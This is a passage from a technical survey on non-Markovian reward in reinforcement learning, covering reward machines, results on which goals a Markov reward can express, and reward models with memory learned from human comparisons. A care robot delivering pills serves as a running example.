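*Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines* (Krug and Neider, March 2026) removes the labels altogether. Each arrow in the machine has a condition on the observation itself, such as 2 ≤ x < 3 for a robot at position x. In the most general version, the agent is given only the form of the condition, and a solver finds the boundaries along with the nodes and rewards.

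When the agent already had the reward machine, this method worked exactly as well as using labels and much better than a neural network that received the last 100 states, which should have included everything relevant. When the agent had to learn the machine in a grid world, it found one that agreed with the true machine on every possible run.

In a continuous version of the same world, it nearly succeeded. It learned a boundary for one office at about x = 4.99995, while the true boundary was at x = 5, so the learned and true machines disagree on a very narrow strip of floor. The agent still performed well, though not optimally.

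These conditions suit positions and speeds, where an interval is meaningful. An event such as "the patient has swallowed the pill" does not correspond to an interval on any single number that a camera produces, so it still requires a detector, which will sometimes make mistakes.

### Acting on a probability for each node

A robot with an unreliable detector can keep a probability for each node instead of committing to one. Suppose the patient takes the morning pill 90% of the time and otherwise leaves it on the tray. The camera misses 10% of the pills that the patient takes and never reports one that the patient did not take. If the camera reports nothing in the morning, the probability that the patient has had the pill is

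0.09 / (0.09 + 0.10) ≈ 0.47

The more likely node is "due", so a robot that acts on the most likely node offers another pill in the evening. But a pill taken then has an expected score of 1 − 11 × 0.47 ≈ −4.2. A robot that uses the probability doesn't offer the pill, and averages 0.9 a day compared with 0.18 for the first robot.

A detector with a low error rate can still often be wrong when it reports a rare event. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (Parac, Nodari and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a coffee sensor that is right 99% of the time, both when there is coffee and when there isn't. Only 2 of the 108 squares on the map have coffee, so when the sensor reports coffee, it is right 65% of the time.

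Parac and colleagues also learn the machine from such data. Their method samples ten possible label sequences from each uncertain record according to the probabilities. A logic-based learning program then looks for a machine that balances simplicity against the number of sequences it gets wrong. The program can therefore ignore some sequences as probable errors, unlike the search for an exactly consistent machine. After each run, the agent compares its probabilities for the nodes with the actual outcome and learns a new machine if they disagree too much on average.

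In the main tests, one or two of the sensors were wrong up to 20% of the time. The method solved three office tasks and three tasks with moving balls, usually about as well as an agent with a correct machine written by hand. It struggled only on the longest office task at the highest noise level, because of one difficult set of maps. An earlier method that assumes its labels are correct did well on the office tasks without noise but much worse with noise. A recurrent neural network failed on all three office tasks.

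Longer tasks are harder because the chance of an error-free run falls exponentially with the number of events. With sensors that were right 80% of the time, agents learned to visit up to three places in order. Performance began to drop at four places and collapsed at five.

In one test with three noisy sensors, the learned machine did better than the correct one. With the correct machine, small false alarms added up until the agent treated the task as finished, and the run ended early. This happened more slowly with the learned machine. The machine that works best with bad sensors may therefore differ from the rule the person had in mind.

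The method also assumes that the agent knows for certain how each run ended, perhaps because a person tells it, and that success scores 1, failure −1 and everything else 0. The pill rule doesn't fit this form because it gives different scores for different events and has no end.

### Machines written by language models

*RM-VLM* (Parac and Ardon, November 2026) builds a reward machine from a task stated in plain English, such as "Place the cube into the drawer". A language model chooses the labels and writes the machine. A vision-language model, which can answer questions about images, then decides which labels are true in each camera image. An earlier system, ARM-FM, also generated machines this way, but it took its labels from the source code of the simulated world, and a hospital has no such code.

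The language model, Gemma-4-31B, wrote a reward machine equivalent to an expert's in 114 of 120 attempts. The other six were malformed, so a simple check would probably catch them. When the expert supplied the labels, all 120 machines were correct.

These tasks were stated very clearly, though, and the test compares the machine with an expert's reading of the same sentence. "Give the patient one pill a day" doesn't specify what to do on the day after a missed pill, so a language model can turn it into a valid machine for a rule that the patient doesn't want.

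Parac and Ardon tested the labels separately, using the expert-written reward machines. The table gives success rates on six of their twelve tasks. The three baselines have no reward machine. One copies the recorded behaviour, and the other two use the vision model to judge the whole task.

| Task | Best baseline | Machine, trusting the labels | Machine, with a probability for each node | Machine, with correct labels |
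|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visit six objects in an allowed order (grid) | 0.00 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Open a drawer and a window | 0.73 | 0.59 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Close both and lock them | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.53 | 0.97 |
| Put a cube in a drawer | 0.06 | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| Pick up three boxes in order (3D) | 0.21 | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Pick up three balls but never a box (3D) | 0.18 | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.58 |

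The reward machine beat the best baseline on all twelve tasks when it assigned a probability to each node. The machine keeps track of past events, so the vision model only has to identify what is currently in view.

Using probabilities mattered most where the labels were unreliable. The method also accounts for which events are possible at each point. For example, if the robot must unlock a drawer before opening it, a false report of an open drawer cannot advance the reward machine too early. An earlier method that tracked probabilities without this information did no better than trusting the labels when the robot had to open the drawer and the window.

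Even so, wrong labels reduced success at closing and locking from 0.97 to 0.53. This was the only task that required the vision model to recognise a closed drawer and a closed window, which it did poorly. A care robot would face a similar difficulty, because a patient who has just swallowed a pill looks much like one who hasn't. Parac and Ardon also need some correctly labelled recordings to estimate how often the vision model is wrong about each label. Someone would have to make those recordings for every new kind of event.

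### Rules that need more than a finite machine

Better labels do not help if the rule needs more memory than a finite machine has. Toro Icarte and colleagues show that a reward machine can express a reward only if the reward depends on which of finitely many regular patterns the history matches. Regular patterns are those a finite automaton can recognise, which excludes patterns that require unlimited counting.

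Suppose a robot takes full pill packs from a store and earns a reward if it later returns exactly as many empty ones. If it can take 0 to k packs, there are k + 1 possible histories, so a reward machine with k nodes must end in the same node after at least two of them. From that node, the machine gives the same reward for returning a given number of packs, even if that number is right after one history and wrong after the other.

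A machine with a counter can follow this rule by adding one for each pack that goes out and subtracting one for each that comes back. A pushdown machine has a stack, a list on which it can add and remove items only at the top. It can check, for example, that a robot puts instruments away in the reverse of the order it took them out. A single counter can't do this if there are several kinds of instrument. But the product MDP then has infinitely many states, so the convergence guarantees for a finite product no longer apply directly.

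If the count has a limit, a finite machine is enough in principle. A patient who stays for 30 days, with two visits a day, can receive at most 60 pills, and a machine with 61 nodes can count them. That is large by current standards, since Parac and colleagues allowed theirs at most 10 nodes.

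## Which goals a Markov reward can express: results since 2019

Reward machines and automata handle one non-Markovian rule at a time. A more general question is whether a Markov reward can express every goal once the state is large enough, and if not, which goals it still cannot express. Since 2019, researchers have proved answers to much of this question.

### The reward hypothesis and its best defence

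In 2004, Richard Sutton stated what he called the reward hypothesis, which most of reinforcement learning takes for granted. He proposed that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single number that the agent receives at each step (quoted in Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022, *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*).

The best defence of the hypothesis is very short. Suppose that a person can score every history h with a utility u(h), and judges a gamble between histories by its average utility. Then let the reward for a step t that follows history h be the change in utility:

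r(t; h) = u(h followed by t) − u(h)

The rewards along any history add up to its utility, apart from a constant, so maximising expected total reward satisfies the person exactly.

For a patient who follows the peak-end rule, for example, successive pain readings of 2, 5, 8 and 4 give utilities of −2, −5, −8 and −6, so the rewards are −2, −3, −3 and +2. The last reward is positive although the patient is still in pain. The reward for a reading of 4 depends on earlier readings, so it can't be a fixed number, but it becomes Markov if the state contains the worst and latest readings.

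Bowling and colleagues call this a trivial way to satisfy the hypothesis. In general the reward depends on the entire history, and an agent with limited memory may be unable to compute it. It is harder to determine which goals have a reward that depends only on the agent's existing state.

### Three kinds of task on a fixed state

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, imagine a designer, Alice, who knows what she wants and must convey it to a learning agent, Bob, through a reward. The states, actions and transition probabilities are fixed, and the reward may depend only on the state, the action and the next state. Alice's task can take three forms:

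- **A set of acceptable policies.** Every policy in the set must be optimal, and every other deterministic policy must be worse. In a looser version, the acceptable policies may differ in value as long as each is better than all the others.
- **A partial ordering of policies.** Alice ranks some policies above others and may leave some pairs unranked. The values of the policies must follow her ranking.
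- **A partial ordering of trajectories.** Alice ranks sequences of states and actions of a fixed length, and their discounted returns must follow her ranking.

Abel and colleagues prove that for each form there are tasks that no Markov reward captures. Their smallest example has two states and two actions, and the agent must take a different action in each state. The pill rule has the same structure if the robot has a clock and the patient doesn't mind when the pill is given. The robot can then give one pill in either the morning or the evening, but it must not give two or none.

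Let x be what a morning delivery adds to a policy's value, and y what an evening delivery adds. The clock moves in the same way whatever the robot does, so relative to never delivering, the policies have these values:

| Policy | Value | Acceptable? |
|---|---|---|
| Never deliver | 0 | no |
| Morning only | x | yes |
| Evening only | y | yes |
| Both | x + y | no |

Delivering only in the evening must be better than never delivering, so y, the reward for an evening delivery, must be positive. But delivering only in the morning must be better than delivering at both times, so y must also be negative. If the state is only the clock, no reward can satisfy both conditions, whatever the discount factor.

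Another of their examples is a robot that must always move in the same direction. In a DeepMind post with the same title, Abel, Precup and colleagues (2021) use a loop around a central obstacle, which the robot may circle clockwise or counterclockwise. Its state is its position. Suppose some Markov reward makes both circuits optimal. Each circuit visits every position, so both directions are optimal choices at every position. In an MDP, any policy that makes an optimal choice in every state is optimal. A robot that shuttles forever between two neighboring positions, going clockwise from one and counterclockwise from the other, is therefore optimal too. If the state also records the last direction, the designer can reward the robot for continuing in that direction.

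A single acceptable policy is easier to express. To make "morning only" optimal, the designer can set x = 1 and y = −1. But Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards to Express Multi-Objective, Risk-Sensitive, and Modal Tasks*, argue that a reward should also rank the other policies correctly, because the learner rarely finds the best one in complex environments. The pill example supports their argument. Any reward that prefers "morning only" to never delivering has a positive x, so x + y is greater than y, and two pills a day rank above one pill in the evening. A robot that learned imperfectly from this reward could settle on an overdose when a safe policy was available.

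Abel and colleagues also describe goals that no Markov reward can express because two policies differ only in a state that neither ever reaches. Every reward gives these policies the same value, even if Alice accepts only one of them. A larger state does not change this, but the failure matters less because the two policies never behave differently.

### An algorithm that finds the reward or rules it out

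A designer can check in advance whether a task has this problem. For a set of acceptable policies, Abel and colleagues' algorithm works as follows:

1. For each acceptable policy, compute how often it takes each action in each state, counting later visits for less. The policy's value is the sum of these frequencies multiplied by the unknown rewards.
2. List the unacceptable policies that differ from an acceptable one in exactly one state, and compute their frequencies too.
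3. Require all acceptable policies to have equal values, and every policy on the list to be worse by at least ε.
4. Use linear programming, a standard method for problems with linear constraints, to find the rewards that make ε as large as possible. If ε is positive, return those rewards. Otherwise, report that none exist.

The list in step 2 is sufficient even though it leaves out most bad policies. Any bad policy can be turned into an optimal one by changing it in one state at a time, without lowering its value at any step. The last policy before this series enters the acceptable set is on the list. The original policy is no better than that one, so it is also worse than every acceptable policy.

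The algorithm runs in polynomial time if the rewards can be any numbers. Abel and colleagues prove that a version of the problem for ranked policies is NP-hard if the rewards can only be 0 or 1.

"On the Expressivity of Markov Reward" tests how often a Markov reward can express a task by running the algorithm on 200 random sets of acceptable policies per setting, usually in environments with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some of the sets had no Markov reward. The share that had one fell as the sets grew larger and as their policies became less alike. It was higher when acceptable policies were allowed to differ in value.

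The exact version is strict, as a small example suggests. Skalse and Abate show that a set of policies can be exactly the optimal set only if it is formed by choosing one or more best actions in each state and accepting every combination of them. Two deterministic policies meet this condition only if they differ in a single state. With four states and three actions there are 81 deterministic policies, and each has 8 others that differ from it in one state. If every policy visits every state, a Markov reward can therefore make exactly those two policies optimal for only 10% of random pairs (8 in 80). People's goals are not random pairs of policies, so this figure does not show how often a caregiver would meet the problem.

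*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward (Extended Abstract)* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2022) also uses the algorithm to test whether the state is sufficient for a task. If it finds that no reward exists, the designer should consider adding to the state. Bowling and colleagues report that a simple procedure for constructing new states, from *Expressing Non-Markov Reward to a Markov Agent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2022), resolves the example with two states. However, the algorithm needs the transition probabilities and a list of acceptable policies, and a designer who had both could give the robot one of those policies.

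### The axioms behind a Markov reward

Bowling and colleagues begin with preferences over histories instead of policies. They build on work by Silviu Pitis in 2019 and by Mehran Shakerinava and Siamak Ravanbakhsh in 2022. In their version, a person compares gambles over finite histories, and the preferences have a Markov reward if and only if they satisfy five axioms:

- **Completeness.** The person can compare any two gambles, even if only to judge them equally good.
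- **Transitivity.** If A is at least as good as B and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- **Independence.** If the person prefers A to B, they also prefer a gamble between A and C to a gamble between B and C with the same odds.
- **Continuity.** If B ranks between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- **Temporal γ-indifference.** Putting the same step t before two futures multiplies the difference in value between them by a number γ(t), which lies between 0 and 1.

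The first four are the classical axioms of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, and they guarantee the utility u that the defence of the hypothesis needs. Adding the fifth gives

u(t followed by h) = r(t) + γ(t) u(h)

which is a discounted sum of Markov rewards, except that the discount may vary from step to step.

A person whose preferences depend on history can satisfy the first four axioms and break the fifth. Let t be taking a pill in the morning. If nothing came before, an evening pill is worth +1 and no pill is worth 0, a difference of 1. After t, the day's total is −9 with an evening pill and +1 without one, a difference of −10. So γ(t) would have to be −10, which the axiom forbids because a discount factor can only shrink the gap between the two evenings, whereas the morning pill reverses their order.

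Bowling and colleagues prove that, given the other four axioms, the fifth is equivalent to memorylessness if γ(t) may be any non-negative number. Memorylessness means that no past step changes which of two futures the person prefers. This is hard to reconcile with the dinner experiments, in which people's choices depended on the rest of the sequence.

The theorem also covers a designer who observes more than the agent does. A nurse who reads the patient's chart can compute a Markov reward from it and send that reward to the robot after each visit. The robot receives the right reward every time, but it cannot tell before a visit whether delivering will earn +1 or −10. To act on the reward, the agent also needs access to a state rich enough to define it.

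### Risk and the running total

A person may also care about the past because of their attitude to risk. Skalse and Abate give the example of someone who prefers a guaranteed reward of 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing, although the gamble averages 5.5. Economists usually explain such choices with a utility that rises more slowly as the total reward grows. If the person values a total of G at √G, the guaranteed 5 is worth 2.24 and the gamble 1.66.

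Skalse and Abate prove that, in general, a new Markov reward cannot express this caution. If the discount factor is at least 0.5 and two Markov rewards rank all trajectories in the same order, then the return under one is a positive multiple of the return under the other, plus a constant. One return therefore cannot be a square root, logarithm or other nonlinear function of the other.

A Markov reward generally cannot express a curved function of the total G, such as √G, because the value of one more unit depends on how much the person already has, and the reward has no access to the total so far. With √G, going from 0 to 1 adds 1, while going from 3 to 4 adds 0.27. Adding the running total to the state solves this, because the reward for each step can then be the change in √G. With discounting, the state must also include the number of steps that have passed. Skalse and Abate note that their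 proof considers every conceivable trajectory. In a tree-shaped environment, where each state can be reached in only one way, the state already determines the past, so a Markov reward can express any curve.

Other kinds of caution are harder to express with a Markov reward. In an example from Bowling and colleagues, an agent receives a reward of 0 or 1 at random, then chooses a second reward of 0 or 1. Its score is its average total minus three times the variance of the total. If it always chooses 1, its average is 1.5 and its variance is 0.25, so it scores 0.75. If it chooses the opposite of the first reward, its total is always 1, so it scores 1. The best policy therefore has to remember the first reward.

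Bowling and colleagues attribute this to the fifth axiom and write that a larger state overcomes it. A larger state makes the best policy expressible here, but it cannot reproduce the full ranking, because a penalty on variance also violates independence. With the same penalty, an even chance of 0 or 10 scores 5 − 75 = −70, so the person would rather have 0 for certain. Even a reward that depends on the whole history cannot produce this preference, because neither outcome of the gamble is worse than 0.

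### Two goals with different discount rates

A need for memory can also appear when a designer combines goals that are each Markov. Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, shows this with an agent that chooses each day between work and play. Play earns 0.5 with a discount factor of 0.5, and work earns 0.3 with a discount factor of 0.9. The agent adds up the two discounted sums:

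| Plan | Value |
|---|---|
| Play every day | 1.00 |
| Work every day | 3.00 |
| Play today, then always work | 3.20 |
| Play for two days, then always work | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play today and work from tomorrow on. But the next day the agent has the same choice and does the same calculation, so it plays again. It ends up playing every day, which is the worst plan in the table.

The agent can avoid this by keeping the weights from its original plan. Judged from the first day, the choices are worth:

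| Day | Adding a day of play | Adding a day of work | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.300 | Play |
| 2 | 0.250 | 0.270 | Work |
| 3 | 0.125 | 0.243 | Work |

Pitis proves that such a change in the weights is unavoidable when γ₁ and γ₂ differ. He assumes that each goal and the combination satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, that the agent's preferences today about tomorrow's choices match its preferences tomorrow, and that two options are equally good under the combination if they are equally good under every goal. Together with two technical conditions, these assumptions imply that the combined value is a weighted sum, w₁V₁ + w₂V₂. After one step, the goals contribute w₁γ₁V₁ and w₂γ₂V₂. The same weights apply again only if these equal γw₁V₁ and γw₂V₂ for a single discount factor γ, which requires γ₁ = γ₂.

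If the discount factors differ, each weight has to shrink at its own rate:

new wᵢ = old wᵢ × γᵢ(s, a)

The weights can then be rescaled together without changing any choice. With constant discount factors, they depend only on the number of steps taken, so adding a clock to the state is enough to make the reward Markovian. If the discount factors vary with the state and action, the weights depend on the states visited and actions taken so far. The result also applies to a robot that serves several people, such as a patient and a nurse, since there is no reason to expect them to discount the future at the same rate.

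Under this solution, the agent follows its first-day preferences forever. On day 50 it still works, although by its day-50 preferences it would be better to play once. Pitis doubts that a long-lived agent should behave this way, and proposes letting the influence of past weights fade. He tests this on an agent whose preferences shift towards occasional play over the first ten steps. If past weights keep their full influence, the plan is worth 3.200 by the agent's first-day preferences. If they keep 90% of their influence at each step, the agent plays once, works for 14 steps and then plays every ten steps, which is worth 3.105 by the same measure. If they keep none, the value is 2.635. A larger state does not determine how much influence past weights should keep, because that depends on whose preferences should count.

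### What the larger state costs

The amount of memory needed depends on how well the designer knows what to remember. The pill rule and the loop each need about one bit, and Pitis's method needs one number for each goal. A designer who does not know which events matter might instead store the last H steps in full. Pitis puts the number of states this creates on the order of (|S| + |A|)^H, where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions. With three states and two actions, ten steps of history could mean almost 10 million states. Abel and colleagues give this growth as one reason for studying Markov rewards.

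Even a small memory can make learning harder if it stores a number rather than a bit. A running total or a set of weights can take very many values, so an agent that keeps a separate estimate for each state will rarely see the same state twice.

A larger state also makes the reward hypothesis a weaker claim. If the state is the full history, any preferences that satisfy the first four axioms can be expressed by a reward. The hypothesis then allows a person's goals to depend on the past in any way, but it doesn't guarantee that an agent could learn them.

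### Goals that no amount of memory makes expressible

Under any reward on histories, a policy's value is the average value of the histories it produces. If an agent flips a coin to choose between two policies, the value of doing so is therefore halfway between theirs. No such reward can express a goal that ranks the coin flip above both policies, whatever the state contains.

Some ways of combining goals rank a random choice between two policies above both policies, which no Markov reward can do. Suppose a robot looks after two patients, and its designer wants to maximise the lower of their expected benefits. Helping only the first patient gives expected benefits of 10 and 0, and helping only the second gives 0 and 10. Flipping a coin once to decide whom to help gives 5 and 5. The lower benefit is therefore 5 for the coin flip and 0 for either fixed policy. Skalse and Abate prove more generally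 that a Markov reward can reproduce a ranking based on several rewards only if the ranking follows a weighted sum of them.

If the designer instead cares about the benefit that the worse-off patient actually receives, the coin flip is no better than either fixed policy, because one patient still gets nothing. This goal assigns a utility to each history, so a Markov reward can express it if the state records both patients' totals.

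Limits on expected totals also violate independence, and Bowling and colleagues show that they violate continuity. But they can express some tasks that a single reward cannot. Miura (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward*, gives the agent several rewards on the same state and accepts every policy whose expected total for each reward reaches a given minimum. This separates the acceptable policies from the others in Abel and colleagues' two-state example. For the pill, one minimum can require enough deliveries and another can prevent too many. Miura proves that this works for any set of deterministic policies, provided no acceptable policy visits states and actions with the same discounted frequencies as an unacceptable one.

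The guarantee does not extend to policies that randomise. A robot that delivers with probability 1/2 at each visit gives one pill a day on average. Its expected frequencies are the average of those for "morning only" and "evening only", so it meets every minimum that both of them meet. But it gives two pills on a quarter of all days and none on another quarter, and its average score is −1.75 a day. By Miura's own condition, no number of extra rewards defined on the clock can exclude this policy, but one bit of memory can.

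Adding memory to the state also does not let a Markov reward express a strict priority for safety. If a safe delivery scores +1 and an overdose scores −10, the robot will deliver a pill whenever the chance of an overdose is below 1/11. A larger finite penalty lowers this threshold, but never to zero. Someone who would accept no added risk of an overdose for any benefit violates the continuity axiom, because they rank every gamble that could end in an overdose below a safe outcome.

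*Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) shows that if preferences satisfy memorylessness and the other classical axioms but not continuity, the reward becomes a list of numbers instead of a single number. The agent compares expected totals by their first entry and uses each later entry only to break a tie. When there is one unacceptable outcome and continuity holds among the safe ones, two numbers are enough, the probability of staying safe and then the expected reward.

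This expresses the priority exactly, but the expected reward then matters only when two options are equally safe, which can make the other goals almost irrelevant. If every route through a hospital carries a slightly different risk, the robot will always take the safest one, however long the patient has to wait.

Values that a person cannot compare are a further difficulty. Bowling and colleagues mention justice and mercy as possible examples. A single number can represent two outcomes as equally good, but it cannot represent a person's inability to rank them.

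Finally, some goals concern what the agent could do rather than what it does. Skalse and Abate call these modal tasks. Their example is an instruction to always be able to return to the starting point, which the agent can satisfy without ever going back. Like Markov rewards, linear temporal logic cannot express this requirement, because its formulas describe only what happens in a run.

In a modal task, the reward depends on the environment's transition probabilities. For example, a hospital robot should be penalized for entering a storeroom if the door locks behind it, but not if the door stays unlocked. Skalse and Abate prove that a modal task always has an ordinary reward for any one set of transition probabilities, but no single reward works for all of them unless the task only appears to depend on those probabilities. Remembering the past does not help a robot that has never tried the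 door, since its history is the same whether or not the door locks. Similarly, Abel and colleagues found that a task defined by a set of acceptable policies can have a Markov reward in each of two environments without having one that works in both.

Skalse and Abate suggest that the robot could learn a separate estimate of how easily it can return from each state, and lose reward where that estimate is low. They describe the algorithm but do not implement it. The estimates would be inaccurate early in training, so the robot might have to lock itself in the storeroom at least once before learning to stay out.

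## Reward models with memory learned from people's ratings and comparisons, 2017 to 2026

A designer who can list the acceptable policies can check whether a Markov reward exists for them. Patients and caregivers usually can't list such policies, but they can say which of two days went better. A reward model is a neural network that learns to predict these judgements, and an agent can then learn to maximise the model's output. The first widely used reward model had no memory of earlier steps.

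### Adding up the steps of a clip

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, ran three processes side by side. The agent acted and learned from the reward model's predictions, people compared pairs of short video clips of its behaviour, and the reward model learned from their choices. The model r̂ assigns a reward to each observation and action, and a clip's total is the sum over its steps. If the totals of two clips are R₁ and R₂, the probability that a person prefers the first is

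P(1 ≻ 2) = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

This is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952 and resembles chess's Elo ratings. The probability depends only on the difference between the totals. A lead of 1 gives the first clip a 73% chance of being chosen, and a lead of 3 gives it a 95% chance. Training adjusts r̂ to make the choices people made as probable as possible.

With this method, simulated robots learned new behaviours, such as a backflip, from about an hour of human feedback. The formula allows for human mistakes, but it adds up a separate reward for each step, so it assumes that what a person sees at one step doesn't affect how they judge another.

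Suppose a caregiver compares whole days and always prefers one pill to none, one to two, and none to two. The pill robot's state is the same at both visits, so the model can fit only one number, c, the reward for delivering compared with not delivering. A day with k pills then has a total of ck, and the model's predictions are

P(one pill ≻ none) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶜ)

P(one pill ≻ two) = 1 / (1 + eᶜ)

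These always add up to 1, so no value of c predicts both preferences better than a coin flip. The best-fitting value depends on which comparisons happen to be in the data:

| Comparisons in the data | Fitted c | What the agent does | True score per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% one against none, 10% one against two | +2.20 | Delivers twice | −9 |
| Half one against none, half one against two | 0 | Has no preference | −9 to 1 |
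| A third of each, including none against two | −0.76 | Never delivers | 0 |

The caregiver's preferences are the same in every row. In the first row, the data contain few overdoses, and the fitted reward leads the robot to give an overdose every day. If the model also tracks whether the patient has had a pill, it can assign the two pills separate rewards and predict all three preferences.

Memory in a reward model only helps if the person giving feedback can see the relevant events. The clips in Christiano and colleagues' experiments lasted one to two seconds. A clip of an evening delivery looks the same whether or not the patient had a pill that morning, so the caregiver couldn't judge it properly, and no reward model could learn the rule from their answer.

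Christiano and colleagues were aware that rewards can depend on history. For Atari games, their reward model took the last four observations as input instead of one, and they suggested in a footnote that a recurrent network could process the whole sequence.

### A hidden state learned from total scores

Early and colleagues trained recurrent reward models of this kind in 2022. The model has to learn both the reward and how the hidden state h, its memory of earlier steps, changes. The only data are trajectories, each labelled with its total reward.

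They treat this as multiple instance learning, a type of problem in which only "bags" of items have labels. Here each trajectory is a bag and its steps are the items, though their order matters. For the pill robot, the bags would be days with totals of 0, +1 and −9. A model that distinguishes a second pill from a first can learn that the second lowers the total by 10 points.

Early and colleagues compared four models. The baseline scores each step on its own and adds up the scores. The other three use an LSTM, a recurrent network that carries a list of numbers from step to step and learns what to keep in it:

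- One LSTM predicts only the total. Its step rewards have to be worked out afterwards, as the differences between its predictions for successive parts of the trajectory.
- Another predicts a reward at each step and adds them up.
- A third does the same but also passes the current state and action straight to its output layer, so that the memory only has to hold what the present doesn't show.

In one of the five test tasks, the treasure zone gave a reward only after the agent had visited the key zone. Three others used the same square. The treasure's value depended on the time in one and on how long the agent had spent charging in another, and in the third the treasure moved. In the fifth task, a lunar lander had to stay on its pad for 50 steps, then take off and hover.

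The third LSTM was the best on average. On the key task, its mean squared error for the total was 0.39, compared with 7.76 for the baseline. The LSTM that predicted only totals did slightly better, at 0.36. But its error on individual step rewards was 0.010, almost the same as the baseline's 0.011, while the third LSTM's was 0.001. A model can therefore predict a person's overall ratings very well and still give the agent poor rewards at individual steps.

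Agents trained on one of these models received the learned hidden state along with their own state. Agents that had the true reward but no hidden state did poorly. On the timer and lander tasks, agents using the third LSTM did better than agents with the true reward and the true hidden state, perhaps because the learned memory was easier to use.

All the labels came from a program that calculated each trajectory's exact total, which is much more informative than the ratings people give. Early and colleagues also swapped some labels at random to imitate human error. On almost every measure, they had to swap at least 30% before the third LSTM did as badly as the baseline did with perfect labels. Random swaps are a mild test, though, because people's errors can be systematic, as when raters follow the peak-end rule. Early and colleagues limited the memory to two numbers because they knew two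 were enough, which nobody would know about a patient.

### Comparisons from people

Kim, Park and colleagues (2023), in *Preference Transformer*, used comparisons that people had made. Their model keeps the Bradley–Terry formula but replaces a clip's total with a weighted sum:

R = Σ_t w_t r̂_t

The model is a transformer, a network that learns how much each part of a sequence matters to every other part. The reward r̂_t depends on all the states and actions in the clip up to step t, while the weight w_t depends on the whole clip, including what happens after t. The model uses weights because people react strongly to remarkable moments.

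The researchers themselves compared pairs of three-second clips, each 100 steps long, making between 100 and 1,000 comparisons for each dataset. Most datasets took no more than ten minutes. They also had a program compare clips by the benchmark's own task reward. The table gives the average scores of agents trained on each reward model. A score of 100 means expert performance in the first two groups of tasks and success on every attempt in the third.

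| Tasks | Who compared the clips | Markov model | LSTM | Preference Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robot in a maze | People | 20.2 | 24.3 | 49.4 |
| | Program | 26.3 | 39.0 | 50.0 |
| Hopping and walking | People | 62.4 | 71.0 | 83.7 |
| | Program | 79.6 | 85.6 | 80.1 |
| Robot arm | People | 72.8 | 68.7 | 74.7 |
| | Program | 77.3 | 73.4 | 77.6 |

When people made the comparisons, the Preference Transformer had the highest average in every group. That isn't enough to show that their judgements depended on history, because the transformer also scored 24 points higher than the Markov model in the maze when a program made the comparisons by adding up Markov rewards. A Markov model could in principle have matched that program's choices exactly. Kim and colleagues suggest that using history helps the transformer find a reward that is easier to learn from, which would be useful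 even if a person's own reward were Markov.

The hopping and walking tasks are better evidence, because the transformer led on them by 21 points with people's comparisons and by less than one point with the program's. However, most of the 21-point lead comes from one of the four datasets, on which the Markov model's results varied greatly between runs.

In the most convincing test, the researchers used 300 comparisons to teach a one-legged robot to do a double backflip, which an agent with a Markov reward failed to learn. The reward model has to keep track of how many times the robot has turned over, because the robot's current pose doesn't show this.

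The agent also maximises a different total from the one this model uses to predict preferences. The weight of a step can depend on later steps, so it isn't available when the step happens. Kim and colleagues therefore train the agent on r̂_t alone. Suppose one clip has rewards of 3 and −1 with weights of 0.2 and 0.8, and another has rewards of 0.5 and 0.5 with equal weights. The weighted totals are −0.2 and 0.5, so the model predicts that the person will prefer the second clip. The unweighted totals are 2 and 1, so the agent will aim for the first.

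The reward model also uses only the most recent 100 steps, so a pill that the patient took earlier has no effect on the reward.

### Whether the agent needs the memory too

In these main experiments, the agent chose its actions from the current state alone, even though its reward depended on history. When Kim and colleagues also gave the agent history, average scores fell. With the Preference Transformer, they fell from 49.4 to 37.8 in the maze and from 83.7 to 76.9 in hopping and walking. With the LSTM, they fell from 71.0 to 51.9 in hopping and walking.

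The "history" given to the agents was a single number, the reward predicted for the previous step. If the pill robot chose an action every minute, that number would be 0 just before the evening visit whether or not the patient had taken a pill in the morning. Kim and colleagues think scores fell because they kept a learning algorithm and settings designed for Markov problems. Early and colleagues' agents received the whole learned memory and did well with it, so the drop in scores is stronger evidence against this particular summary than against memory in general.

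### Learning an automaton by asking for comparisons

The memory of an LSTM or a transformer is a list of numbers that a caregiver can't read. An automaton is much easier to check. Hsiung, Biswas and Chaudhuri (2023), in *Automata Learning from Preference and Equivalence Queries*, showed how to learn one from comparisons. Their algorithm, REMAP, adapts Angluin's L*, which asks a teacher for the output of one sequence at a time. REMAP asks which of two sequences has the higher output:

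1. It makes a table of label sequences and puts an unknown in place of each output.
2. It asks the teacher to compare sequences, using a sorting method to avoid asking about every pair. If two outputs are equal, their unknowns become one.
3. Once the table settles the nodes and the arrows between them, a solver finds numbers for the unknowns that agree with all the answers.
4. The teacher checks the resulting machine. If it is wrong, the teacher gives a sequence on which it fails and the correct output, and the process continues.

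If the teacher's answers are consistent and the checks are exact, REMAP always finds the smallest correct machine. For a machine with n nodes and k possible outputs, it needs at most n + k − 1 checks. The number of comparisons grows at most in proportion to mn² ln(mn²), where m is the length of the longest counterexample. In tests on 14 tasks from the reward-machine literature, all with a program as the teacher, REMAP used about 0.21 N ln N comparisons for N different sequences. For 1,000 sequences, that is about 1,460 comparisons, while L* uses 1,000 direct questions.

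For a care robot, learning from comparisons is safer than trial and error because the caregiver can compare descriptions of two days, including one with an overdose, without anyone being given one.

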